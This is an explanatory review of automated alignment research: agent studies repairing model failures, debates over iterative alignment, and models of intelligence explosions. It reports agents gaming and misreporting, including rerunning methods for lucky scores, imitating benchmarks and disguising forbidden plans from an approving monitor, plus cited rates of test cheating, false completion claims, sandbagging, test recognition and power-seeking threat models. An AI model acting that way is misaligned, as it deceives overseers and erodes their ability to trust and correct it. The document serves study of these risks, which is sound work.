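In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the more practical job of training existing models to stop misbehaving in ten specific ways. The study first appeared in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well enough to measure.

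For each failure, the agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers withheld another test from the agents.

| Failure | What the model does | Test kept from the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | Repeated pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | A new family of disguises |
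| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | New text-adventure games |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries against their sources |
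| Social bias | Lets people's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Cases under European data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal | Choices between reward and ethics in a game |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

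The research loop works as follows.

1. Four agents write a survey of earlier research on the failure.
2. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and the results so far. Each chooses a method.
3. The agent describes its method in a short paper, which it cannot change once results arrive.
4. A monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or learns from a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the paper matches the code.
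5. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
6. A separate program scores the trained model and adds the result to a shared leaderboard.
7. The agents return to step 2. They stop after 48 hours, or earlier if scores no longer improve.

Each benchmark is scored with the PGR formula, using the untrained model's score as the lower point and a perfect score as the ceiling. The result is the share of this gap that the method closes. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards balanced progress across benchmarks. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is about 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the overall score is zero.

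The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Their best method closed 82% of the gap on deception but 26.4% on sycophancy.

The deception method is an example of such a fix. A small model that can correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital may still repeat that it is Sydney when continuing a passage that contains that claim. The agent made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, and trained the model to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. Training on false statements alone might have taught the model to contradict everything it read.

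Agents working on the same failure tended to use the same kind of method, usually one already common in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents therefore mostly adapted and combined known techniques.

### How far the repairs carry over

On all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. The original models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, so the larger ones had at most about 33 billion.

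The researchers also used Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, to hold conversations of one, three and five turns with each model. The agents' methods reduced the failure in almost every case. These results are the best evidence in the main study, because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods. But the auditor and the judge were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a blind spot common to Claude models could affect both a repair and its test.

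By design, each unseen test covers the same cause of failure as the method's benchmarks, but in a new setting, because a model that lies under pressure may need a different repair from one that lies on instruction. A method that passes does more than fit the format of its benchmarks, but it may not fix the same behaviour when it has another cause.

Using several benchmarks was essential. When agents working on prompt injection had only one benchmark to improve, their winning solution closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

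Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. Petri rates misbehaviour from 1 to 10, with lower ratings better. On deception, the untrained model rated 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases, the method from the middle of the leaderboard achieved most of the measured improvement in safety. But Chen and colleagues checked only four methods on each failure, so they leave open whether progress stops beyond that point.

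The repairs also reduced the models' ability to follow detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check meant to protect general ability detects only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. The first version of the study states that the chosen methods "preserve" general capability, and the later version states that they "largely" do.

In a further experiment, agents spent a week trying to repair ten failures at once in each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. These runs used a different list of ten, including self-harm and child safety. The easiest way to look safer on all of them is to refuse more requests, so the researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. On the smaller model, the best accepted method scored 21.6. The highest score of all was 48.0, but the method that achieved it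 failed the refusal check. If the researchers had not foreseen this shortcut, they would have accepted that method even though it made the model less useful.

### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could use AI assistants to find papers and write the proposal. The team then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

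The human ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips that trained the target models, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

The comparison is uneven because the human researchers submitted a plan and could not improve it after seeing results, while the agents tested about 150 methods for each failure and learned from every score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero, but a second attempt might have fixed some of these. The later version of the study makes the difference clearer by calling the human methods "one-shot".

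The side with more attempts also benefits more from luck. Suppose every method is equally good and each measurement is typically off by 3 points in either direction. The best of 150 scores will then look about 8 points better than it should, while the best of four, roughly the number of ideas people had per failure, will look only about 3 points better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

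The people in the study may also not have been the strongest researchers available. Those at the leading companies might have had more resources and more reason to produce their best ideas.

The team then tested whether human ideas make good starting points. Thirty runs that began from a human proposal did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. Their suggestion applies only to the choice of method, because both sets of runs began with a survey of mostly human-written research, and people had already chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules.

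### A weaker model works on a stronger one

The agents in these experiments were much more capable than the models they repaired, whereas in iterative alignment each generation must help to align a stronger one.

Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 (a copy saved partway through training). The two models score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The checkpoint had already had some training aimed at alignment, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

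Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't propose new training methods. It worked on all ten failures at once, and Petri measured the results. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model refuse harmless requests more often or made it better at recognising tests.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Published training procedures for open models have used hundreds of thousands of examples or more, though they had broader aims than fixing these ten failures.

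The result shows that a model can improve the measured behaviour of a slightly stronger one, but the gap between them was only two points, so it doesn't show how much weaker the helper could be. The comparison with the released model also favours Sonnet 5, which worked directly on the ten failures in the audit, while Anthropic's usual training has to serve many other purposes. The researchers then chose Sonnet 5's best attempt using the same audit that produced the score of 65%.

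Sonnet 5 corrected faults that Petri measured, so the result depends on Petri's ability to find such faults in a stronger model. Sonnet 5 did not have to decide whether Opus 4.8 was trustworthy. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive later training on other tasks. If such training undid the improvements, a developer would have to repeat the repair and the checks.

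### Checking the agents for cheating

Because of what agents had done in the weak-to-strong study, the researchers checked the transcripts of all 1,601 methods in the main experiments. The transcripts include the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Claude Sonnet 5 read each transcript in sections and scored them for suspicious behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the flagged transcripts in full.

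They confirmed cheating in 39 transcripts, or 2.4%, including attempts that failed. In 26 of these, the agent ran the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent made training data that imitated a benchmark. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that had to approve it. Some transcripts fell into more than one group.

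Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, thanks to a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The study reported none of them as its best.

The true amount of cheating could be higher. Opus 4.8 checked agents that also ran on Opus 4.8, and the check works best when an agent writes down what it intends to do. Anthropic notes that this model's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its reasoning, but that later models' attempts may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

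### What AI systems have taken over so far

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates kinds of work that people often discuss together. The table applies this division to the two Anthropic studies.

| Type of work | What it involves | How much the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | Designing and running experiments for a given aim | Nearly all of it, once people had chosen the measure |
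| Conceptual research | Working out what to aim for and how to measure it | Very little |
| Direct alignment work | Making a particular system more aligned | Part of it, when Sonnet 5 made training data for Opus 4.8 |

Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual research, even though researchers usually do it alongside their experiments. In the second Anthropic study, people inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before accepting it. They also decided what counted as a failure and which side effects would disqualify a method. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main limit on alignment research.

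He expects companies to automate empirical alignment research without any special effort, because it takes much the same skills as research that makes AI more capable. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated conceptual research could mislead people without their noticing. Cotton-Barratt thinks that automating conceptual research well would come close to solving alignment, because the same systems could then work out how to automate the rest safely.

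He also warns that developers may become better at designing training that aligns a system than at measuring whether it is aligned. Developers could then get a worse system by choosing the training method that scores best than by following their best judgement. The rejected method that scored 48.0 by refusing more shows how this could happen.

In a November 2026 LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul called for one large benchmark covering many kinds of safety research. The post concentrates on tasks with a numerical result that anyone can check, such as auditing games. Existing benchmarks, including AuditBench, cover only parts of the field. A broad one could show which tasks people can delegate to which models, and might lead companies to compete on safety research as they do on other abilities. If a new model did unexpectedly badly, that could also raise suspicion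 that it was underperforming on purpose. According to the post, OpenAI has reported such a case with its model GPT-6 Astra.

frmsaul suggests that people could give these tasks even to models they don't trust, because checking the result is easy. The weak-to-strong agents show a difficulty with this. Their scores were easy to check, but some came from extracting the answers. A benchmark would need hidden tests, like those in the second study, and people would have to replace them as models and developers adapted to them.

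Testing successive models on the same tasks could measure how much better newer models are at empirical alignment research, and developers could compare that improvement with the growth in general capability. The two Anthropic studies don't provide this measurement because their agents worked on different problems as well as running on different models. Shared tests would be much less informative about conceptual research, where people still have no agreed way to score the answers.

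## Whether a chain of small steps can be trusted

Automated researchers have so far worked only on single steps, towards targets that people chose. Iterative alignment needs many steps in a row, and the later ones would involve systems that no person can check directly. Nobody has run such a chain, so people who disagree about whether to trust one rely mostly on argument, with some evidence from the steps developers have already taken.

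### The case for small steps

The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* answers a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay accepts one of their main points, that nobody can predict what an AI system will do once it is far more powerful and has far more options than it did in training. It proposes never making such a jump. People would first train a system on research tasks that would take a person about a year, and trust it only with similar tasks. That system would help build a slightly more capable successor, which would help build the next.

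Dividing a large jump into small ones might only hide the difficulty, since the last system is just as far beyond human understanding. The essay argues that more capable systems do work that is harder to evaluate, but they also do more of the evaluating. If a late generation designed a swarm of solar collectors to surround a star, human engineers couldn't check the design, but the generation just before it might be able to. People would then need to know whether that earlier generation was trustworthy, and so on back to a system whose work they could judge themselves.

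Small risks add up over many steps. If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, it has about an 82% chance of surviving ten steps and just under a 50% chance of surviving 35. If developers notice and repair half the failures, the risk per step falls to 1%, and the chance of survival stays above 50% for 68 steps.

Some researchers therefore rely more on fixing mistakes than on getting every step right. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that developers can "evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has worked at two AI safety organisations, argues that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital, improve slowly during training, and have so far followed a very smooth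 trend. He also thinks the first models in the chain are a good starting point, since models learn to understand human values from their training text. He left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

### The one-try argument

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that people must align the first system able to take over the world without having tested it in a situation where it could. Earlier tests involve systems that can't take over, and these may behave well simply because rebellion would fail. If the first system that could take over is misaligned, nobody will be able to correct it.

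Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone will die. This claim is narrower than their book's title suggests. *The title is reasonable*, a defence of the book, points out that they don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, or deny that people can build useful systems that fall short of it.

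Small steps don't answer this argument by themselves, because a step that adds little capability can still let a system do much more. A clerk who has handled the petty cash honestly for ten years is no cleverer on the day she gets sole control of the company's accounts, but her honesty has never been tested with that much control.

Garriga-Alonso would reply that no such day comes, because many AI systems gain power gradually and at the same time, while rivals and earlier models watch. These conditions make a sudden takeover by one new model less likely. They give less protection against the danger that Chan and colleagues raised, in which a misaligned model corrupts its successor's development, because the model wouldn't need to seize power to do that.

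Yudkowsky and Soares also reject asking AI for help. They think a merely human-level AI couldn't work out how to align a superintelligence, and that one clever enough to do so would be too dangerous to trust. The essay argues that the helper doesn't have to be that clever. It proposes running large numbers of systems that people can trust with a year of ordinary machine-learning research. A thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher could do more than any single genius, and it isn't obvious why working together would make them want to take over.

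One weakness in this reply is that a year of research is full of unexpected obstacles. A system that handles them can probably reason well in general, including about why it works for its makers and whether it wants to. If so, training on research tasks would not guarantee that the system thinks only about research.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky on safe but useful AI

Yudkowsky had debated the same question with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah summarized their debate, Yudkowsky and Ngo corrected the summary, and Shah and Yudkowsky then had a long exchange.

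Ngo suggested that people could build AI systems that do better alignment research without making long-term plans in the real world. Such systems might be safe, because the danger of an AI comes from its ability to plan and pursue large changes in the world. Shah's summary called them "narrow", which Ngo found misleading because he meant any system without the intelligence and agency to destroy the world, including a general system that only answers questions. He also disagreed that such systems would be harmless, because plenty of people would be willing to use them destructively.

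Yudkowsky replied that the danger lies in the work itself, and compared a safely weak system that does world-saving work to "nonwet water". He argued that if a system can do alignment research well enough to matter, training has already produced something capable of lethally dangerous work, whatever method the system uses.

He suspected that the idea sounds plausible only while it stays vague. He asked what a safe AI would do to help with alignment, and saw three possible answers.

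| What the AI does | Yudkowsky's verdict |
|---|---|
| Explains how to build a safe superintelligence, as if from a future textbook | Powerful enough, but deadly |
| Helps with literature reviews | Safe, but far too weak |
| Helps to translate a model's internal activity into human language | Worth trying, but not enough |

He argued that if literature reviews could save the world, people should already be paying humans $50 million to write them. He said of the last answer that better tools would give people stronger evidence that a system was planning to kill them, but no way to make it stop.

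Shah chose the last answer. He expected AI systems to become very good at connecting a model's internal activity to human concepts without needing broad abilities or long-term plans. He also pointed to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. Adversarial training changes the model, so Yudkowsky's complaint doesn't fully apply, although Yudkowsky considered such methods too weak.

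The concrete examples clarified where Yudkowsky and Shah disagree, though they didn't settle the argument. Yudkowsky demands help strong enough to stop any careless developer from destroying the world. Shah thinks even methods that don't solve the problem can raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal, perhaps by enough. He also expects AI systems to move gradually from shallow rules of thumb to real planning, and he thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change.

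Events since then have partly favoured Ngo and Shah. Agents that nobody believes could take over the world have found new training methods and reduced several kinds of measured misbehaviour in other models. Yudkowsky would probably count this work among the methods he expected to be insufficient, and the results don't show that he is wrong.

### Honest researchers and wrong conclusions

Yudkowsky's objections concern systems that are dangerous because of their goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the chain could fail even if no agent has a hidden aim. They worry that research will look convincing but be wrong, leading a developer to deploy a misaligned system in the belief that it is safe. They leave aside sabotage by a scheming system and the case where research finds no solution and everyone knows it.

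In their version of the chain, people and copies of generation N produce an overall safety assessment of generation N+1, an estimate of how likely the new system is to be scheming. The assessment might be a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe to train or deploy in a given setting, or just one person's judgement. Either way it should be calibrated, meaning that among systems with an estimated 2% chance of scheming, about 2% are scheming.

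If generation N+1 will do alignment research, the assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess generation N+2. So the chain can continue only if each generation is honest and produces work that its overseers can evaluate.

Whether people can evaluate research depends on the kind of task. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, and divide the fuzzy ones by how well people can judge the results.

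| Kind of task | How people judge the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | By clear criteria on which experts agree | Proving a theorem |
| Fuzzy, easy to supervise | Reliably, though the criteria are hard to state | Saying whether a picture contains a bus |
| Fuzzy, hard to supervise | Without clear criteria, and with systematic mistakes | Deciding what an experiment on one model implies about another |

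Systematic mistakes lean in the same direction, so adding reviewers doesn't cancel them out, just as majority voting doesn't remove the mistakes that copies of a model share.

Capability research contains fewer of these tasks, because researchers can train a model, measure what it can do and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes and model organisms. They then have to judge how far the results apply to the real system, and that judgement is fuzzy even when every experiment gives a clear result.

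Scientists have often made such judgements badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. Physicists corrected the mistake because they kept testing their ideas. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't depend on this kind of correction, because people may deploy a misaligned system on the basis of an optimistic assessment before anyone finds the mistake. The corrections that encourage Leike and Garriga-Alonso all began with a visible failure.

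### Why mistakes by AI could be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that mistakes in alignment research will be harder to find when AIs do the research than when humans do. The first is that developers train AI agents to produce work that people approve of, which removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the rest.

Suppose an agent's work contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers catch nine in ten of the obvious errors and one in ten of the subtle ones, and training removes whatever they catch. After two rounds, only about nine of the 100 errors remain, one obvious and eight subtle. But the reviewers, who caught 82% of the errors in the first round, would now catch only about 18%. If they judged the work by how few errors they found, they would think it better than it is.

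AI systems also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't anticipate. An agent might store a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model under test can read the name and realise it is being tested. Models can also identify who wrote a text from clues too faint for people to notice, so they may recognise a test from signs that no reviewer thinks to check.

Other reasons have to do with scale. Agents produce far more research than people do, which leaves reviewers less time for each result. Agents that share weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Agents may eventually design the metrics that other agents optimize, and a flaw in one metric would affect all the later work that relied on it. Finally, an argument that a superintelligence is safe might depend on concepts that people can't understand.

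Bowkis and colleagues cite results showing that agents will sometimes pass off bad work as good. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. But these tasks have clear criteria for success, and researchers caught the cheating. Nobody has measured how much bad work has escaped notice in research that is harder to judge.

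Reviewers of AI research also have some advantages. They can read a full record of what an agent did, run the same agent again on an altered problem, and ask for as many checks as they have the resources for, which is more scrutiny than a human scientist would accept. This scrutiny helps most with mistakes that reviewers would recognise if they saw them, and less with errors of judgement that they share with the agent.

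### Ten studies and one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound and reports its uncertainty correctly. The studies may depend on the same assumption, and whoever combines them may not know it.

Suppose a developer has ten studies that each conclude generation N+1 is not scheming. Each study has a 20% chance of being misleading, meaning it would give this result even if the system were scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

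Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory has a 5% chance of being false, and every study misleads when it is false, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 5%, nearly 500,000 times higher than if the studies were independent. Each study can still have a 20% chance of misleading, so a reviewer who examined them one at a time would find no difference between the two cases.

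The shared assumption greatly changes the final assessment. Suppose the developer initially thought the system was as likely to be scheming as not, and that an honest system would always pass. If the system passed ten independent studies, the chance that it was scheming would be about one in ten million. With the shared assumption, the chance would be about 4.8%, or one in 21. A developer who treated the studies as independent would deploy the system with far too much confidence.

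Ninety more studies that depend on the theory would barely lower the chance that all of them mislead, which would still be at least 5%. A single further study that doesn't depend on the theory, with the same 20% chance of misleading, would lower it from about 5% to about 1%. So the variety of a developer's studies matters more than their number, but the number is what automated research makes easy to increase.

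The hard part is detecting a shared assumption. Two papers that use the same interpretability technique are easy to link, but others may share an assumption that nobody has stated. Comparing papers in pairs can also miss connections involving three or more papers. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a third result records whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but together those two determine the third.

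The links can also change from one generation to the next. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to influence its own training. Every study that had assumed this was impossible would then fail at the same time.

A developer could ask an agent to pick out a few decisive studies, which would make the links easier to follow. But people would then be trusting the agent's judgement about which studies matter, which they can't easily check. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies have proposed drawing the dependencies as a network and calculating how uncertainty spreads through it. This helps with the dependencies somebody has thought of.

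### Two remedies and their gaps

If human approval doesn't show whether this kind of work is correct, developers can't teach agents to do it well just by rewarding work that people approve of. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives.

One approach is to train agents on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which people can score, might become good at designing a new experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. This is plausible because both tasks require understanding why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns what those tests reward rather than how to detect honesty. People would have to judge the new experiment to find out whether the skill carried over, and they chose the easier task because they couldn't judge the harder one.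 They would need either a theory that predicts how training carries over or a better way to judge the harder task.

Scalable oversight is meant to supply better judgement by breaking a hard question into easier ones. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how much weight to give an experiment on a particular model organism. Experts may disagree about the answers, but most existing schemes assume that one person can answer each small question correctly. Dividing the question still helps if people judge the parts better than they judge the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research.

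The answers then have to be combined. Debate usually treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so one wrong step is enough to refute it. A safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, and no existing scheme handles this well. The stability condition in prover-estimator debate allows for errors that coincide, but it protects only conclusions that change little when that happens. It doesn't protect the conclusion in the example of the ten studies, which changes completely.

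### Difficulties that have not yet arrived

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks most current models are fairly well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that this is weak evidence that later generations will be, because developers have not yet encountered the main problems expected to make alignment hard. People can still judge what current models do by reading their output. They sometimes need AI help, but only because the records are very long.

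In early 2024 he listed three ways training might produce a misaligned system and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic.

| How misalignment could arise | Estimate in early 2024 | What happened by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce it | 5–10% | Little sign of it, so he lowered the estimate to 1–5% |
| Training by reward brings out a bad character that the model can already imitate | 10–15% | Several cases, all easy to detect |
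| Training on long real-world tasks creates a system that seeks power | 20–25% | Hardly any evidence, because developers had done little such training |

The last of these worries him most. A system trained to run a company for profit over many years earns more reward if it gathers resources and influence and avoids being shut down. With enough of this training, it may acquire long-term goals of its own. It would then have a reason to act as though it shared its developers' goals, because otherwise they might retrain it. Once it does this well, it earns full reward whatever its real goals are, so training no longer corrects them.

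For the second kind, he expects detection to become harder. The bad characters seen so far tend to state their intentions in their chain of thought, and some behave like villains from fiction. A weak model can't convincingly imitate a cunning superintelligence, so training that rewards success does little to reinforce that character. A more capable model could imitate one well, and the same training might then reinforce it.

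Hubinger calls it "a very good plan" to use automated researchers on these problems, but he doesn't think people can put off the hard parts until those researchers exist. Automation will come gradually, so people will probably still be doing much of the work when the hard parts arrive. The automated researchers must themselves be aligned, which might require solving some of the hard parts first. People who haven't worked on the hard parts won't know what to ask an automated researcher for, or how well it is doing. And if developers are racing, they may not have time to do everything at the end.

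He sees more hope in reading a model's internal activity than in watching its behaviour. A more capable model will be better at acting well in a test, but not necessarily at avoiding thoughts about the test. For systems beyond human judgement, he expects the best evidence to come from first trying out the whole training procedure on model organisms with faults people can check. Developers would then have good reason to trust the procedure even if they couldn't judge the system it produced. This approach keeps some benefits of trial and error, but it assumes that the practice cases resemble the real one.

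### How much people can hand over

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith argues for trying hard to automate alignment research. He thinks people have "a real shot" at doing so safely but could fail in many ways. He is aiming for an AI that can do this research as well as the best human experts. He would start with empirical research, where experiments give clearer feedback, and use the results to make progress on conceptual questions. The main obstacles he considers are the difficulty of judging the work, scheming by the AIs doing it, and a shortage of time and resources.

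A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that capability research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. People can measure capability research by objective results such as revenue and start again if it fails, but for alignment they have only their own fallible judgement and may not get a second attempt. If so, each generation of AI would speed up capability work more than alignment work, even at a company that put equal effort into both.

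In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Vincent Conitzer (2026) writes that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms". If AI systems improve AI systems and also do all the alignment research, then building the first automated researcher is the last alignment work that people do. Nothing people do afterwards can change the outcome, whether or not that first system is aligned with humanity. Conitzer allows a possible exception if the system could faithfully simulate human beings and consult them. Without a faithful simulation, it would be consulting its own model of what people want, which an aligned AI would presumably have anyway.

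Conitzer's logic is sound, but it doesn't show that the plan is useless. The last system that humans have to align might be only a little more capable than they are, and aligning it could be much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends handing over to AI systems that are only slightly above the minimum capability required. Handing over means letting these systems do virtually all the work of building aligned successors, as well as manage outside risks and make strategic decisions.

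Conitzer doubts that people could do even this last piece of work well, because they don't yet know which outcomes to prepare for. In October 2026 he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The proposals ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to preventing an AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they differed so much because the members were imagining different futures.

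He doesn't think it would be enough to have a person whose only job is to approve each step. Even an experienced judge deciding on bail may hesitate to overrule a simple program that labels someone "high-risk". People would find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argued that an even more capable one was safe. In iterative alignment, people therefore need to be able to reject a generation, and they need enough independent evidence to know when to do so.

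### The premises in dispute

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Leike, who argues for correcting failures along the way, also told Transformer that developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. The two sides reach different conclusions because they disagree about four premises.

| Premise of the chain | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
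|---|---|---|
| A slightly more capable system is only slightly harder to align | Progress has been smooth, and developers have repaired many faults | No step has yet produced a system that people can't judge |
| An AI can be useful for alignment research while still too weak to be dangerous | Agents have improved the measured behaviour of other models | They have done little conceptual research |
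| People will notice failures in time to correct them | Most known faults have been easy to see | Some models recognise tests, and nobody can count the faults that people missed |
| People can combine many results into a sound assessment | Reviewers can allow for the links they know about | No one has shown that they can find the rest |

The evidence for the first premise depends partly on how one measures a step. Suppose each generation can complete tasks twice as long as the previous generation could. Measured in hours, the steps keep growing, from one hour to two, then two to four. But each model might beat its predecessor equally often, in which case the steps look constant when measured by win rate. The chain requires the older model to be able to check the newer one's work, and neither measure tests that directly.

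Skill at solving one generation's problems also may not help with the next. A team that stops a model from inventing facts hasn't necessarily learned how to stop it from flattering its users. In computer security, engineers have fixed faults for decades without running out of them, because new features keep adding more. Alignment may be similar, in which case oversight work would have to grow faster than capability just to keep up.

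Researchers can begin to test the last premise now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so that the right answers are known but the agents haven't seen them. Another test would ask non-experts to judge specialist work with AI help and compare their verdicts with those of experts. In a more adversarial test, one team tells an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them using its own agents. If researchers repeated these tests with each generation of agents, they could see whether people were getting better or worse at judging the research that the next assessment would depend on.

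## How fast capability and alignment research can each grow

Even if people can judge a new generation of AI, they need time to do it. How much time they have depends on how much AI speeds up building the next generation, and whether that is enough also depends on how much AI speeds up alignment research. Researchers have modelled the first speed-up in some detail and measured parts of it.

### Ord's model of an intelligence explosion

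Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, works out the mathematics of the fastest cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He starts from an equation that economists often use for feedback:

Ȧ = k × A^r

Here A measures an AI system's capability, Ȧ is the rate at which A grows, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r measures how strongly current capability affects the rate of progress. If r is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of progress, and A grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed interest rate.

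Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. If r is ½, the next two take about 17 and 24 months, so growth slows. If r is 2, they take 6 and 3 months, and all later doublings, however many, occur within two years of the start. Ord calls this singular growth because A reaches infinity at a finite date. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to do that. Some factor the equation leaves out must start to limit growth before that date.

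Ord's main point is that the equation treats feedback as instantaneous, whereas developers have to design and train a system before it can help with the next one. He calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by then, even if every generation squares the capability of the last.

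Singular growth therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. In an example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the times shrank more slowly, to a half, a third, then a quarter of the first and so on, their sum would grow without limit and there would be no singularity.

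| Outcome | Generation time | Gain from each generation |
|---|---|---|
| Singular growth | Shrinks towards zero fast enough | Can be small, as long as the total has no limit |
| Ever-faster growth without a singularity | Reaches a minimum | A larger percentage each time |
| Progress faster by a fixed multiple | Reaches a minimum | The same percentage each time |
| Fading progress | Reaches a minimum | Shrinks as capability nears a ceiling |

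Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI shortens the generation time, settle at a higher fixed rate, and eventually taper off. If each generation is 20% more capable than the last, and the generation time falls from ten months to one, progress ends up ten times as fast, with a decade of progress every year. Ord considers this dangerous even though it is not an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

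In iterative alignment, the time people spend checking a system is part of the generation time. If a developer always spent at least a week checking each generation before using it to build the next, that alone would rule out singular growth. But up to 52 generations could still pass in a year, and a week may be far too short to check one properly.

### When software alone could accelerate

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked in 2025 whether AI could set off an explosion by improving its own software, with no new chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then estimated how fast and how long it might run. They assume that AI has replaced all human researchers at a company, so software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour. Whether progress then accelerates depends on a ratio:

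returns to software research = λα / β

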